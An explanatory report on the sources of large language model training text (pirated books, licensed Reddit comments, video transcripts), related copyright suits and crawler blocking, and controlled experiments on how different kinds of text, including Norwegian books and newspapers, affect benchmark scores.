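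Meta listed Books3 as a source for its first Llama model in 2023 but has given no comparable list for later ones. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors, internal messages showed employees discussing and arranging downloads from LibGen. The plaintiffs' lawyers said Meta downloaded 81.7 terabytes through Anna's Archive, a site that gathers several pirate libraries. That figure is a poor guide to the amount of text, because a scanned book can take up many times as much space as its words. The messages are still strong evidence that Meta deliberately used pirated books. Meta also tested whether books improved its models, but controlled experiments are better evidence on that question than court records.

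Less is known about the other companies. Filings in the authors' case against OpenAI revealed that the company had deleted Books1 and Books2, the two undescribed collections behind GPT-3, in 2022. In 2026, 404 Media reported on rare books traced to an Amazon AI facility. This suggests that Anthropic isn't alone in collecting printed books for AI, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on them. The evidence about Grok is weaker still. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* covers suits filed in November 2026 by two publishers and a group of authors, who allege that the companies behind the chatbot used pirated copies. SpacexAI's European summary mentions scientific texts and official documents but not books, which doesn't establish whether books were used.

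### Comments and social media posts

Reddit sells access to its users' posts and comments. Before its stock market launch in 2024, it told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. One of these, with Google, is reportedly worth $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a licence in May 2024. Press estimates put it at about $70 million a year, though neither company has confirmed a price.

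Under the licences, both companies can get Reddit comments in bulk and in an orderly form, with new ones constantly added. It is unclear from the licences how much of this text ends up in training, because both deals also let the companies display Reddit content in their products. The companies may be paying partly for retrieval, which is how the advice about glue on pizza reached Google's search summaries.

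Neither OpenAI nor Google mentions Reddit in its European summary. They didn't have to, because the form covers whether a company has commercial licences but not with whom. OpenAI answered the licence question with "Other" rather than yes or no, and added that it "does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data".

Reddit has also sued companies that it says took its content without paying. In a suit filed in June 2025, it alleges that Anthropic's crawlers visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit also cites a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers described using Reddit data. The paper is better evidence of training on comments than the visits are, because crawlers can fetch pages for other reasons. However, it concerns research models from before Claude.

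A second suit targets SerpApi and other firms that allegedly collected Reddit content from Google's search results, as well as Perplexity, an AI search company. According to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, a Manhattan judge has let most of the case against SerpApi proceed. Reddit says it published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's service reproduced the contents within hours. If so, this is good evidence of scraping but not of training, because text that appears in answers that quickly almost certainly came from retrieval.

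Companies with their own social networks don't need a licence to train on their users' posts. GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data* reports that Meta's privacy director told Australian legislators the company trains on public posts going back to 2007. This is strong evidence because it is the company's own admission. Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025) reports that Meta decided that year to add European users' public posts and comments, but not private WhatsApp messages.

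SpacexAI lists X posts among Grok's text sources but says it leaves out posts by users who have opted out. The Swiss data protection authority (FDPIC) confirmed in *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025) that people can object to the use of their public posts. Under pressure from the Irish regulator, X agreed to keep EU users' public posts out of Grok's training permanently, according to Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*. SpacexAI's European summary mentions the opt-out but not this promise, so it is unclear whether the current corpus includes posts from Europe.

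### Video transcripts

The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. The report relied on people with knowledge of the work, and OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech is 9 billion words, or roughly 12 billion tokens. That is four times the length of the Wikipedia text used to train GPT-3, but about a thousandth of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

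OpenAI's 2026 summary makes the newspaper's account more plausible. The company reports over a million hours each of "publicly available" audio and video for GPT-6 Astra, "represented in part through transcripts". It doesn't mention YouTube, and the match with the newspaper's figure may be a coincidence, because the form's top range starts at a million hours.

The evidence is firmer for a much smaller set of transcripts. In July 2024, Proof News published an investigation of the Pile's subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos. Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and Salesforce had confirmed in their own papers and statements that they trained models on the Pile. However, the subtitles make up less than 1% of the Pile, and a company may use it for a research model rather than its main product.

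Google has the easiest access to YouTube because it owns the site. It told CNBC in 2025 that it trains AI models on some YouTube videos, but its European summary refers only to "video clips" and similar material.

Transcripts are easy to miss in Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5. The company marks audio and video as "Not applicable" but lists the output of "speech to text models" under synthetic data. Claude has therefore probably learned from recorded speech, although Anthropic doesn't identify the recordings or say how many there were.

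### Fair use and blocked crawlers

Which of these sources stay available in the United States depends largely on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, Alsup and the judge in the Meta case, Vince Chhabria, both found that training on books was fair use, but Chhabria warned that such copying would often be illegal and attributed his ruling to the authors' weak evidence of harm. In September 2026, according to Williams, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open. The next major decision may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling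 about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the companies argue their models learn from works instead of reproducing them, while the publishers argue that unlicensed copying creates products that compete with their own. If the publishers win, developers will need either more licences or more text of the kind in the Common Pile.

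Website owners can also try to keep their pages out of future corpora by listing the parts of their site that crawlers should avoid in a file called robots.txt. The file doesn't block crawlers that ignore it. OpenAI and Google say that their crawlers follow it, and Anthropic says the same but adds "where appropriate".

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues measured how far restrictions on crawling had spread through C4, Google's 2019 collection of web text. Within a year, sites accounting for about 5% of its tokens had fully barred AI crawlers. Among the most important and best-maintained sites, the figure was over 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

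Blocking is especially common among news publishers. The marketing company BuzzStream checked 100 leading British and American news sites around the end of 2025 and found that 79% barred at least one crawler that gathers training data. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. Unlike robots.txt, its system can refuse to send a crawler the page.

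Blocking a crawler doesn't remove copies that others have already made. Common Crawl's older snapshots still contain pages from sites that have since opted out. OpenAI says it also takes steps to apply robots.txt rules to public datasets, but it doesn't say whether it uses a site's current rules or those in force when the page was copied. A developer that applies the current rules may still miss copies of an article on other sites, where the original publisher's robots.txt file has no effect.

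## Experiments comparing kinds of web text, including comments and transcripts

Researchers compare kinds of text by training small models on different text, with the same number of parameters and tokens, and evaluating them on the same tests. Knowing that a company licensed Reddit comments or transcribed a million hours of video isn't enough to determine whether that text improved its chatbot.

The tests are nearly all multiple choice, and the model usually doesn't write anything. A program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers and counts the most probable one as its choice. The two main studies use the same nine benchmarks:

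- MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge: science exam questions
- OpenBookQA: questions that take several steps of reasoning
- CommonsenseQA: everyday knowledge
- HellaSwag: choosing the ending of an unfinished passage
- PIQA: handling physical objects
- SIQA: social situations
- WinoGrande: working out what a pronoun refers to

Random guessing would score about 31% on average.

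### One kind of text at a time

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a classifier to sort English web pages by register, the linguists' term for a kind of text defined by its situation of use. They then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, for 100 billion tokens, and another on an unsorted sample of the same pages. They chose a lightly cleaned version of the web page collection because cleaning rules might remove more of one register than another.

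| Text the model trained on | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | pages with both labels | 46.5% |
| Unsorted web pages | all registers | 45.7% |
| Description | pages about one thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 44.7% |
| Instructions | recipes, how-to guides | 44.7% |
| Narrative | news, blogs | 44.1% |
| Information | wikis, information sites | 43.7% |
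| Discussion | forums | 43.1% |
| Speech | interviews, speeches | 42.2% |
| News only | news articles | 41.8% |
| Advertising | commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | automatically translated pages | 37.4% |
| Lyrics | songs, poems | 35.8% |

Unsorted web pages did better than all but one of the narrower selections, so variety itself has some benefit. Forum discussion and speech did worse than most kinds of ordinary prose, though far better than advertising. The low score for news is harder to explain, and Norwegian experiments with newspapers had the opposite result.

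The collection held only 32 billion tokens of speech, so the model trained on speech went through its text about three times. The repetition probably didn't cause its poor results, since earlier research suggests that up to four passes do little harm. The lyrics model had even less text, but it was already behind in its first pass, and none of the nine tests measures songwriting.

The models' results varied widely between tests, so a different choice of tests would have changed their ranking by average score. The instructions model did better than almost all the others on PIQA and HellaSwag but was among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Speech and opinion text helped on CommonsenseQA. Narrative text helped with social situations and pronouns, but the model trained on it scored barely above chance on ARC Challenge, where the information model did best.

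### Adding discussion and speech to a mix

Myntti and colleagues next combined the more successful registers in equal parts, adding one at a time, and again trained every model on 100 billion tokens. The MMLU column below isn't in the paper but can be calculated from two differently weighted averages in its appendix.

| Mix | Average of nine tests | MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted web pages | 45.7% | 30.7% |
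| Instructions, description, and pages that instruct and inform | 46.6% | 29.8% |
| The same plus opinion | 47.5% | 30.9% |
| The same plus narrative | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| The same plus discussion | 46.4% | 30.2% |
| The same plus speech | 46.5% | 30.3% |

All five mixes beat the unsorted web on average. The two best also beat a model trained on FineWeb, a widely used cleaned web corpus, which scored 46.6%. Adding discussion lowered the average by 0.9 points, though it slightly raised the MMLU score. The researchers say speech also lowers scores, but adding it to the mix with discussion made almost no difference. They trained only one model per mix, and MMLU scores this close to the 25% expected from guessing are unreliable, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

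Even the drop of 0.9 points doesn't prove that forum text does harm. The total amount of text was fixed, so every addition left less room for the rest. Opinion made up a quarter of the best mix but only a sixth of the mix with discussion. As Myntti and colleagues acknowledge, forum text may just be less useful than the text it displaced. Replacing the forum text with the same amount of ordinary web pages would help settle this. If the score dropped just as far, the smaller share of the better registers would be the cause.

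The best mix was drawn from a pool of 280 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what Olmo 3 used in pretraining. A developer training a large model on trillions of tokens soon runs out of recipes and reviews, and then has to decide whether new forum threads would improve the model more than a fifth pass through the same recipes.

### Predicting a better mixture

Equal proportions are unlikely to be the best, and testing every possible mixture isn't feasible, so Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used small models to predict a good one. They first sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, such as health or sports, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest. Topic and format are nearly independent, since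 a page on almost any topic can be a tutorial or a comment section.

The prediction method was similar to the one for Olmo 3. The researchers trained 512 models of 50 million parameters, each on a billion tokens from a different random mixture, and measured how much probability each model assigned to the right answers in practice questions from MMLU and HellaSwag. When searching for the best mixture, they capped each format and topic at 6.5 times its natural share.

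Together, the 512 models used about as much computing time as two models with a billion parameters each. When the researchers tested the method on 50 held-out mixtures, the predicted ranking closely matched the real one, with a correlation of about 0.9. The test models were the same small size, though, and Wettig and colleagues say it is uncertain how well the predictions hold for larger ones.

They tested the predicted mixtures on models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 29 billion tokens. Models trained on random pages from the corpus scored 51.6% on average. Changing only the proportions of formats raised the average to 53.4%, changing only those of topics raised it to 53.7%, and changing both raised it to 54.6%. Five worked examples preceded each question, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Myntti and colleagues.

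The table shows what happened to some of the formats, alongside the proportions that result from two quality filters.

| Format | Original share | Predicted mixture | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 19.7% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
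| Tutorials | 3.6% | 20.3% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.9% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Transcripts | 2.5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The predicted mixture has almost no transcripts and a quarter less text from comments, but 3.5 times as much from question-and-answer forums and 5.7 times as much from tutorials. Users write both comments and forum posts, but the two differ in form. A Stack Exchange page, where someone asks a question and others answer it, is much like a test question, whereas a comment section may consist mostly of reactions to an article that isn't on the page.

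The best proportions also depended on the test. For MMLU alone, the method raised academic writing to 16.8% and slightly increased comments. For HellaSwag alone, it cut academic writing, comments and question-and-answer forums and raised tutorials to 20.2%. It reduced transcripts in both cases.

Two other experiments support the link between practical how-to text and HellaSwag scores. In one, Myntti and colleagues' instructions model performed strongly. In the other, Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on their openly licensed collection and on several older ones. The model trained on their collection came first on MMLU and ARC but did significantly worse on HellaSwag and PIQA than models trained on ordinary web text. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports.

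Topic and format don't capture everything that may matter about a text. For example, *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) points out that studies of data mixing have left out narrative structure, even though stories may teach a model things that encyclopedia articles don't.

### How quality filters choose pages

A mixture sets how much of each kind of text to include, while a quality filter scores individual pages. Wettig and colleagues compared their mixture with two well-known filters, using each filter to pick the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens from the same corpus.

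FineWeb-Edu is a set of web pages selected for being educational. Its developers had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, rate the educational value of web pages, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings, because running the large one on billions of pages would have cost too much.

The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a set of examples, most of which are conversations with GPT-4. It is very simple, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Olmo 3's quality classifier works similarly.

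Neither filter checks whether a page is true, and such filters can favour some groups' writing over others'. Both still raise the average test score, FineWeb-Edu from 51.6% to 54.2% and the DCLM filter from 51.6% to 55.1%. When the researchers applied the filters within each kind of text, so that the selection followed the predicted mixture, the average rose further, to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 56.1% with the DCLM filter. Choosing better pages and choosing better proportions of each kind of text therefore improve scores partly independently.

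Filtering pages by a single score may also make a corpus too uniform. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuraWeb* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM lose rare knowledge this way. They scored pages on nine qualities, including logic, completeness and practical helpfulness, and selected for variety as well as quality. They also loosened some older cleaning rules, including one that discarded pages with too few letters, which had removed pages full of formulas along with garbled text. Their models with 3 billion parameters did 1.8% better on average than models trained on the best earlier collections. This result gives some support to selecting for variety, but the researchers changed the cleaning, the removal of duplicates and the selection all at once, so the gain may have come from any of them.

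### Why more comments and transcripts can go with better scores

The DCLM filter doubles the share of transcripts and increases the share of comments by half. The predicted mixture reduces both shares, but the filter and the mixture both improve the scores.

Part of the explanation is that the filter selects particular pages within each format, while the predicted mixture takes them at random. The filter keeps about 15% of the corpus overall, but about 30% of transcripts and just over 20% of comments, so both formats gain share even though most of their text is discarded. The pages it keeps are those worded most like a chatbot's explanations, whereas the predicted mixture reflects the value of a typical transcript or comment thread.

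Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each filter's gain comes from its mix of topics and formats. They copied each filter's proportions but chose the pages within each kind at random. With FineWeb-Edu's proportions, the average was 53.8%, a gain 84% as large as the filter's own. With DCLM's proportions, it was 52.8%, a gain 35% as large. Most of DCLM's advantage therefore comes from which pages it picks within each kind, and its extra comments and transcripts may contribute little or nothing.

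The results are consistent with each other if, for these nine tests, a typical transcript is less useful than a typical tutorial and a carefully chosen comment is more useful than an average web page. But the experiments don't prove that transcripts are less useful, because the predicted mixture changed the shares of all 24 formats at once. Transcripts made up only 2.5% of the original text, and the larger shares of tutorials and academic writing could account for the whole improvement.

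Comments may help models answer questions about social situations. The predicted mixture of formats improved eight of the nine scores, but the score on SIQA, a test about social situations, fell from 49.9% to 47.4%. SIQA was also low with FineWeb-Edu (47.9%), which halves the share of comments, and higher with the DCLM filter (50.7%) and the mixture of formats predicted for MMLU alone (50.6%), which both increase it. This pattern is plausible because comment threads are full of people reacting to one another. However, some mixtures that weren't based on formats scored just as high, and a handful of runs that differ in many other ways can't establish a cause.

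### Single comments or whole threads

The way developers flatten forum threads can also affect the scores. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, compared three ways of doing this with Reddit, while they were building the corpus for an older generation of Olmo models:

- every post and every comment as a separate document
- the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, with the opening post on its own
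- the opening post and all its comments in one document

Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. Separate comments gave the best results, even though separating them cuts replies off from the messages they answer. The researchers suspect that the artificial formatting needed to join the messages hurt performance, but they left that question to later research.

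The tests also could not measure whether a model had learned from whole threads how one speaker responds to another, because the program ranked fixed answers to each question. The experiment gives a reason to separate comments if the aim is a higher HellaSwag score, but it does not show which format would produce a better conversation partner.

The finished Reddit collection contains little of what most people would call chat. Soldaini and colleagues removed all comments shorter than 500 characters or with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes), which excluded most one-line jokes, retorts and unpopular advice. They also removed posts from banned or sexually explicit forums. The remaining documents average about 240 tokens, or roughly two or three paragraphs.

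Several teams expect forum text to help chatbots in ways that these experiments don't test. Kandpal and colleagues included forums partly because forum text might teach a model to follow the structure of a conversation. Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti (2026), in *TESTIMOLE-CONVERSATIONAL*, expect their collection of 30 billion words from Italian forums and newsgroups to help with informal dialogue, practical problems and specialised subjects, but they also warn that it contains blatant misinformation. These expectations are reasonable, but neither team reports an experiment that isolates the effect of forums on conversation.

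The clearest gain from forum content so far came when Olmo 3's developers turned Reddit posts into multiple-choice questions, which raised the MMLU score. This suggests that Reddit contains knowledge that helps on exams, though practice with the question format may explain part of the gain. The result is also weak evidence about the value of the original comments.

### Transcripts of web pages and of videos

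The poor results for speech don't settle whether video transcripts are useful training data, because neither study tested machine transcripts of YouTube videos, which OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Myntti and colleagues' speech register consists of interviews and speeches on web pages, and Wettig and colleagues' transcript label includes newspaper interviews. Editors have usually tidied such text.

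Raw video captions are probably worse training data than edited interviews. *LiveCC* (2025), which trains a video model on YouTube captions, describes them as generally low in quality, with no punctuation and often with garbled characters. A language model trained on them unedited would learn to predict text without sentence boundaries.

Stray text in transcripts can also turn up in a model's output. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes preparing YouTube subtitles to train a French and English model. The developers used only subtitles without an "automatically generated" label and removed emojis, notes such as "[Music]", and subtitle creators' credits. They removed the credits because they had seen Whisper, which was trained on similar material, insert one when the recording was silent. Subtitle files often show a credit in the final seconds of a video, when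 nobody is speaking, so Whisper had apparently learned to associate silence with a credit. Careful cleaning can prevent this sort of error, so a low score for uncleaned transcripts would partly reflect the lack of cleaning.

Speech-like text is much more valuable when the task involves speech. *No Audio, No Transcripts, No Problem* (2026) tested ways of adapting speech recognition to new subjects such as banking and healthcare. The researchers gave a program the same content either as written prose or as conversation. In healthcare, the written version raised the share of words the program got wrong from 6.85% to 7.63%. In all five subjects tested, the error rate with the conversational version was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than with real transcripts. In retail it was lower, at 17.18% compared with 17.59%. A speech recogniser is not a chatbot, but the experiment shows that the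 usefulness of a text can depend heavily on how well its style suits the task, even when the information is the same.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

People judge a chatbot partly by whether it understands vague requests, remembers what they said earlier, answers in a suitable tone and asks questions when it needs to. These are the abilities that comments and transcripts seem most likely to improve, but none of the nine benchmarks measures them. Myntti, Wettig and Soldaini and their colleagues also tested only base models and didn't fine-tune them into chatbots, so they couldn't see whether the effects of different pretraining text survive fine-tuning.

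In Wettig and colleagues' tests, models trained on filtered pages answered more exam questions correctly but were worse at predicting the web as a whole, including its informal writing. Their perplexity on ordinary web pages was 14.0 with the DCLM filter and 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu, compared with 12.1 for the model trained on random pages. The filtered models' developers may be happy with that trade-off, since much of the web is advertising and clutter that no chatbot needs to imitate.

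Soldaini and colleagues measured perplexity on hundreds of different kinds of text, giving each labelled source equal weight. Models trained on collections with many sources, such as the Pile and Dolma, did better than models trained only on web pages. This supports training on varied sources, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from Reddit rather than from scientific papers, code or books.

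A more direct way to judge style is to compare a model's writing with people's. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, had seven open chat models write texts in five registers: conversation, academic papers, how-to articles, stories and news reports. The prompts described the situation, such as the speakers and topic of a conversation, without quoting the original text. The researchers then counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as past-tense verbs, and calculated how far each model's counts were from those in human texts. As a baseline, they calculated the distance between two samples of human texts.

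In all five registers, every model's text differed more from human text than human texts differed from each other. The gap was especially large for conversation, many times larger than for how-to articles when measured against the differences among human texts. The models' dialogue was less personally involved than real conversation and closer to informational prose. The models also used longer words than people in every register. Showing them up to three human examples helped only a little.

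This fits the idea that chatbots learn too little from real conversation, but the study didn't vary the training data, and fine-tuning may be an equally important cause. Nieth and colleagues cite earlier research in which a base model from the Llama family wrote much more like people than the fine-tuned version did. If fine-tuning is the main cause, adding transcripts to the pretraining corpus might do little to make a finished chatbot sound more natural.

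## Experiments that add or remove books

Controlled experiments with books are rarer than those with web pages, because few researchers can legally use a large collection of recent books. The National Library of Norway is one institution that can. Under the country's legal deposit law, it has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in Norway. In late 2023, organisations representing rights holders demanded payment for any use of their work in AI training, and the government asked the library to measure how much that work contributes.

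### The Norwegian experiment

The library and two universities compared two collections of training data (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*). The base collection has 40 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia, code, government reports, and books and newspapers that the library had permission to share. The extended collection has 82 billion words. It adds 18 billion words from books and 9 billion from newspapers, all under copyright and controlled by publishers.

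The two collections differ by more than the protected text, because the researchers also added about 15 billion words of other material, such as foreign web pages and code, to keep the languages in balance. The base collection already had 1.9 billion words from books and 3.3 billion from newspapers, so the experiment measures the effect of adding many more books, not of having any.

The researchers trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters:

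- Four core models, two on each collection. One of each pair started from scratch and the other from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. All four trained on about 256 billion tokens.
- Nine models that began as the from-scratch base model and trained for another 40 billion tokens, each on a different selection of the protected text.
- Four versions of the core models fine-tuned on nearly 5,000 example instructions and answers.

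They tested the models on 28 tasks covering nine skills. Each skill has a score out of 100, and the total is the sum of the nine. The table shows scores for the models trained from scratch, before fine-tuning.

| Text added | Words added | Total score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 414.0 | |
| Everything in the extended collection | 42.0 billion | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | 441.0 | +6.5% |
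| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | 436.8 | +5.5% |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 billion | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Books first written in Norwegian | 13.4 billion | 427.9 | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 billion | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 billion | 409.5 | −1.1% |
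| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | 408.2 | −1.4% |

### Which skills improved

All ten models with added text scored higher than the base model on Norwegian language, which covers commas, grammar correction and idioms. The base model scored 38.3 and the others between 41.2 and 58.2. All ten were also better at judging whether a review was positive or negative. World knowledge hardly changed. It rose from 41.1 to 43.4 with the extended collection and was at most 41.9 with any of the nine selections.

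Reading comprehension and summarisation got worse with all nine selections. These models trained on only books or newspapers for their last 40 billion tokens, which may have weakened abilities they had learned from more varied text. The model trained on the whole extended collection from the start improved at both skills.

The nine models also had more training than the base model they are compared with. De la Rosa and colleagues report no control model trained on the same number of extra tokens, 40 billion, of freely available Norwegian text, so part of the improvement in Norwegian may come from more training in the language. Extra training can't explain why fiction and translated books made the models worse overall.

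The ranking depends heavily on one odd result, the newspaper model's translation score of 52.9, compared with 41.6 for the base model. None of the models trained on both newspapers and books scored above 40.6, which is hard to explain if training on newspapers improves translation. Without the translation tests, newspapers improve the total by 4.0%, books by 4.3%, and nonfiction and newspapers together by 7.5%, while fiction lowers it by only 0.4%.

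The researchers trained only one model for each selection, so nobody knows how much the totals would vary if they repeated the training. They also scored each model by its best result across several prompts and numbers of worked examples, which can raise a score by chance. Differences of a few points between selections are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Fiction

The fiction model scored lower than the base model on fairness and truthfulness, reading comprehension, world knowledge, summarisation and translation. It did slightly better on common sense, and had the highest score of all the models for variation and readability (64.3, compared with 59.7 for the base model). This last score reflects how much a model repeats itself, how long its sentences are and how many long words it uses, rather than how good the writing is.

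None of the 28 tasks tests the skills that models seem most likely to learn from novels. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language. Their models also processed text in pieces of only 2,048 tokens, a few pages of a novel, which is too short to show how an event in one chapter affects a later one.

The selections also differed in size, with 5.3 billion words of fiction and 12.4 billion of nonfiction. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the fiction model went through its text more than twice as often. If a Norwegian word averages 1.5 tokens, the fiction model made about five passes. The two smallest selections, fiction and translated books, had the two lowest scores. But size can't be the whole explanation, because newspapers had half as many words as all the books combined and still scored higher.

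### Why the gain nearly disappeared

The protected text made much less difference to models that started from Mistral 7B. Adding it raised the total from 480.3 to 483.0, a gain of 0.6%. The model without it was better at world knowledge, sentiment and Norwegian language.

De la Rosa and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the amount of text matters more than its quality, and Mistral 7B had already trained on so much text that adding more brought smaller returns. The other is that Mistral's undisclosed training data already included similar books and articles. They couldn't check this, and they regret not starting from a model with public training data, such as OLMo.

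Without further training in Norwegian, Mistral 7B scored 448.0, higher than the model trained from scratch on the whole extended collection. It was much worse at Norwegian language and summarisation but far better at world knowledge and reading comprehension. Much of what the tests measure evidently carries over from English, so Norwegian books can add less.

Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between the from-scratch models, from 6.7% to 2.9%. The base model gained 31.4 points from the example instructions, more than it would have gained from the extended collection. All of this improvement came from Norwegian language and translation, where a few thousand well-chosen examples helped more than billions of words from books and newspapers. The other seven skills together fell slightly. One likely reason for the improvement is that the examples taught the model what kind of answer the tasks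 required. Some also dealt directly with Norwegian words and expressions.

The models that started from Mistral are probably a better guide to the value of books for commercial chatbots. Protected text made up a third of the extended collection, probably a far larger share than books have in a commercial corpus. The comparison is still inexact, because adding Norwegian books to a mainly English model differs from adding English books to an English corpus.

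### Newspapers in Norwegian and news in English

The newspaper model beat the base model, but a model trained only on news did badly in the English web experiments. The results differ mostly because the tests differ. The newspaper model's entire gain came from Norwegian language and translation, while its combined score on the other seven skills fell from 334.2 to 329.4. The nine English benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not comma use or translation.

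The Norwegian and English results are closer when the tests are similar. The Norwegian common-sense test is adapted from CommonsenseQA, one of the nine English benchmarks. Newspapers in the training data lowered the score on this test from 39.9 to 37.8 and raised the world-knowledge score by less than half a point.

Another difference is that the English model was trained only on news, whereas the Norwegian model was trained on a broad collection before its 40 billion tokens of newspapers. Well-edited Norwegian is also much scarcer on the web than well-edited English, so a newspaper archive adds more to Norwegian training data.

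Models trained without about 1 billion words of newspapers from the base collection performed about as well as the originals. The researchers removed the newspapers and trained these new models for release after some rights holders saw the original results and objected to how the library had interpreted its agreements with them.

### Meta's tests of pirated books

Meta ran experiments before deciding to train on pirated books. In October 2022, it downloaded LibGen to find out whether the books were useful for training, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Meta planned to license those or similar works if the books proved useful.

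A Business Insider article, reposted by the blog newscontroller (2025), described some results that became public through the lawsuit. Adding science, technology and fiction books improved a Llama model's result by 4.5% on a benchmark that is probably BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Adding only fiction improved it by 6%. On SIQA, the test about social situations, gains reached 5.5%.

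These figures conflict with the poor results for fiction in the Norwegian experiment, though not on every skill. Fiction and translated books both improved common sense in that experiment, and narrative web pages helped with social situations in English, so stories may well teach a model something about how people behave. But Norwegian fiction lowered reading comprehension, which is closer to what BoolQ measures.

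The published accounts leave out details needed to judge the gains, such as the size of the models, their original scores and the number of runs. Two benchmarks picked out for a news article may also not be typical of the rest. It is unclear whether Meta increased the total amount of text. The blog describes adding books, but dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training* says Meta replaced some of its training data with them.

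In court, both sides had reasons to play down the books' value. In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the authors' lawyers argued that Meta didn't need to pirate books, since it had also built models without LibGen. They said the pirated works made Meta's models only "marginally better" relative to some competitors. Mason (2025), in *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books*, reports Meta's argument that no individual book by the authors had any economic value as training data. Meta's expert said a single book changed benchmark scores by less than 0.06%, according to a Vanity Fair passage quoted by Vincent.

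The expert's figure is almost no evidence of the value of books as a whole. Removing any one web page would make no measurable difference either, yet a model trained without any web pages would be much worse. Meta's employees were more enthusiastic about books in private, and one wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

### What models remember from particular books

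Another way to measure the effect of books is to test finished chatbots on what the books say. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) did this with 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3. They took up to 100 short passages from each book, each containing a single name, then hid the name and asked the model to supply it. In one passage, from *The Lightning Thief*, a character pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the missing name is Grover. No model averaged more than about 16% correct, but people score 0% on similar tasks.

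Popular books are more likely to be in a pirate collection such as Books3, but they are also more likely to be quoted on the web, so comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication years. Nearly 14% of the books in Books3 were published in 2013 or 2014, and few were published after 2018. If a book's publication year affects a model's score only by changing the book's chance of being in Books3, comparing years with many and few Books3 titles shows the effect of the collection.

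By this method, being in Books3 raised the score by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 for GPT-4o, or 23% and 21% relative to each model's average. The relative increases were 7% to 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and close to zero for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The effect was larger for little-known books, which makes sense because models can learn the names in famous books from reviews, summaries and quotations.

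For the most popular books, however, the estimated effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. Training on a book is unlikely to make a model worse at recalling its characters, so publication year may affect the scores in some other way. For instance, people have had much longer to quote and discuss older classics.

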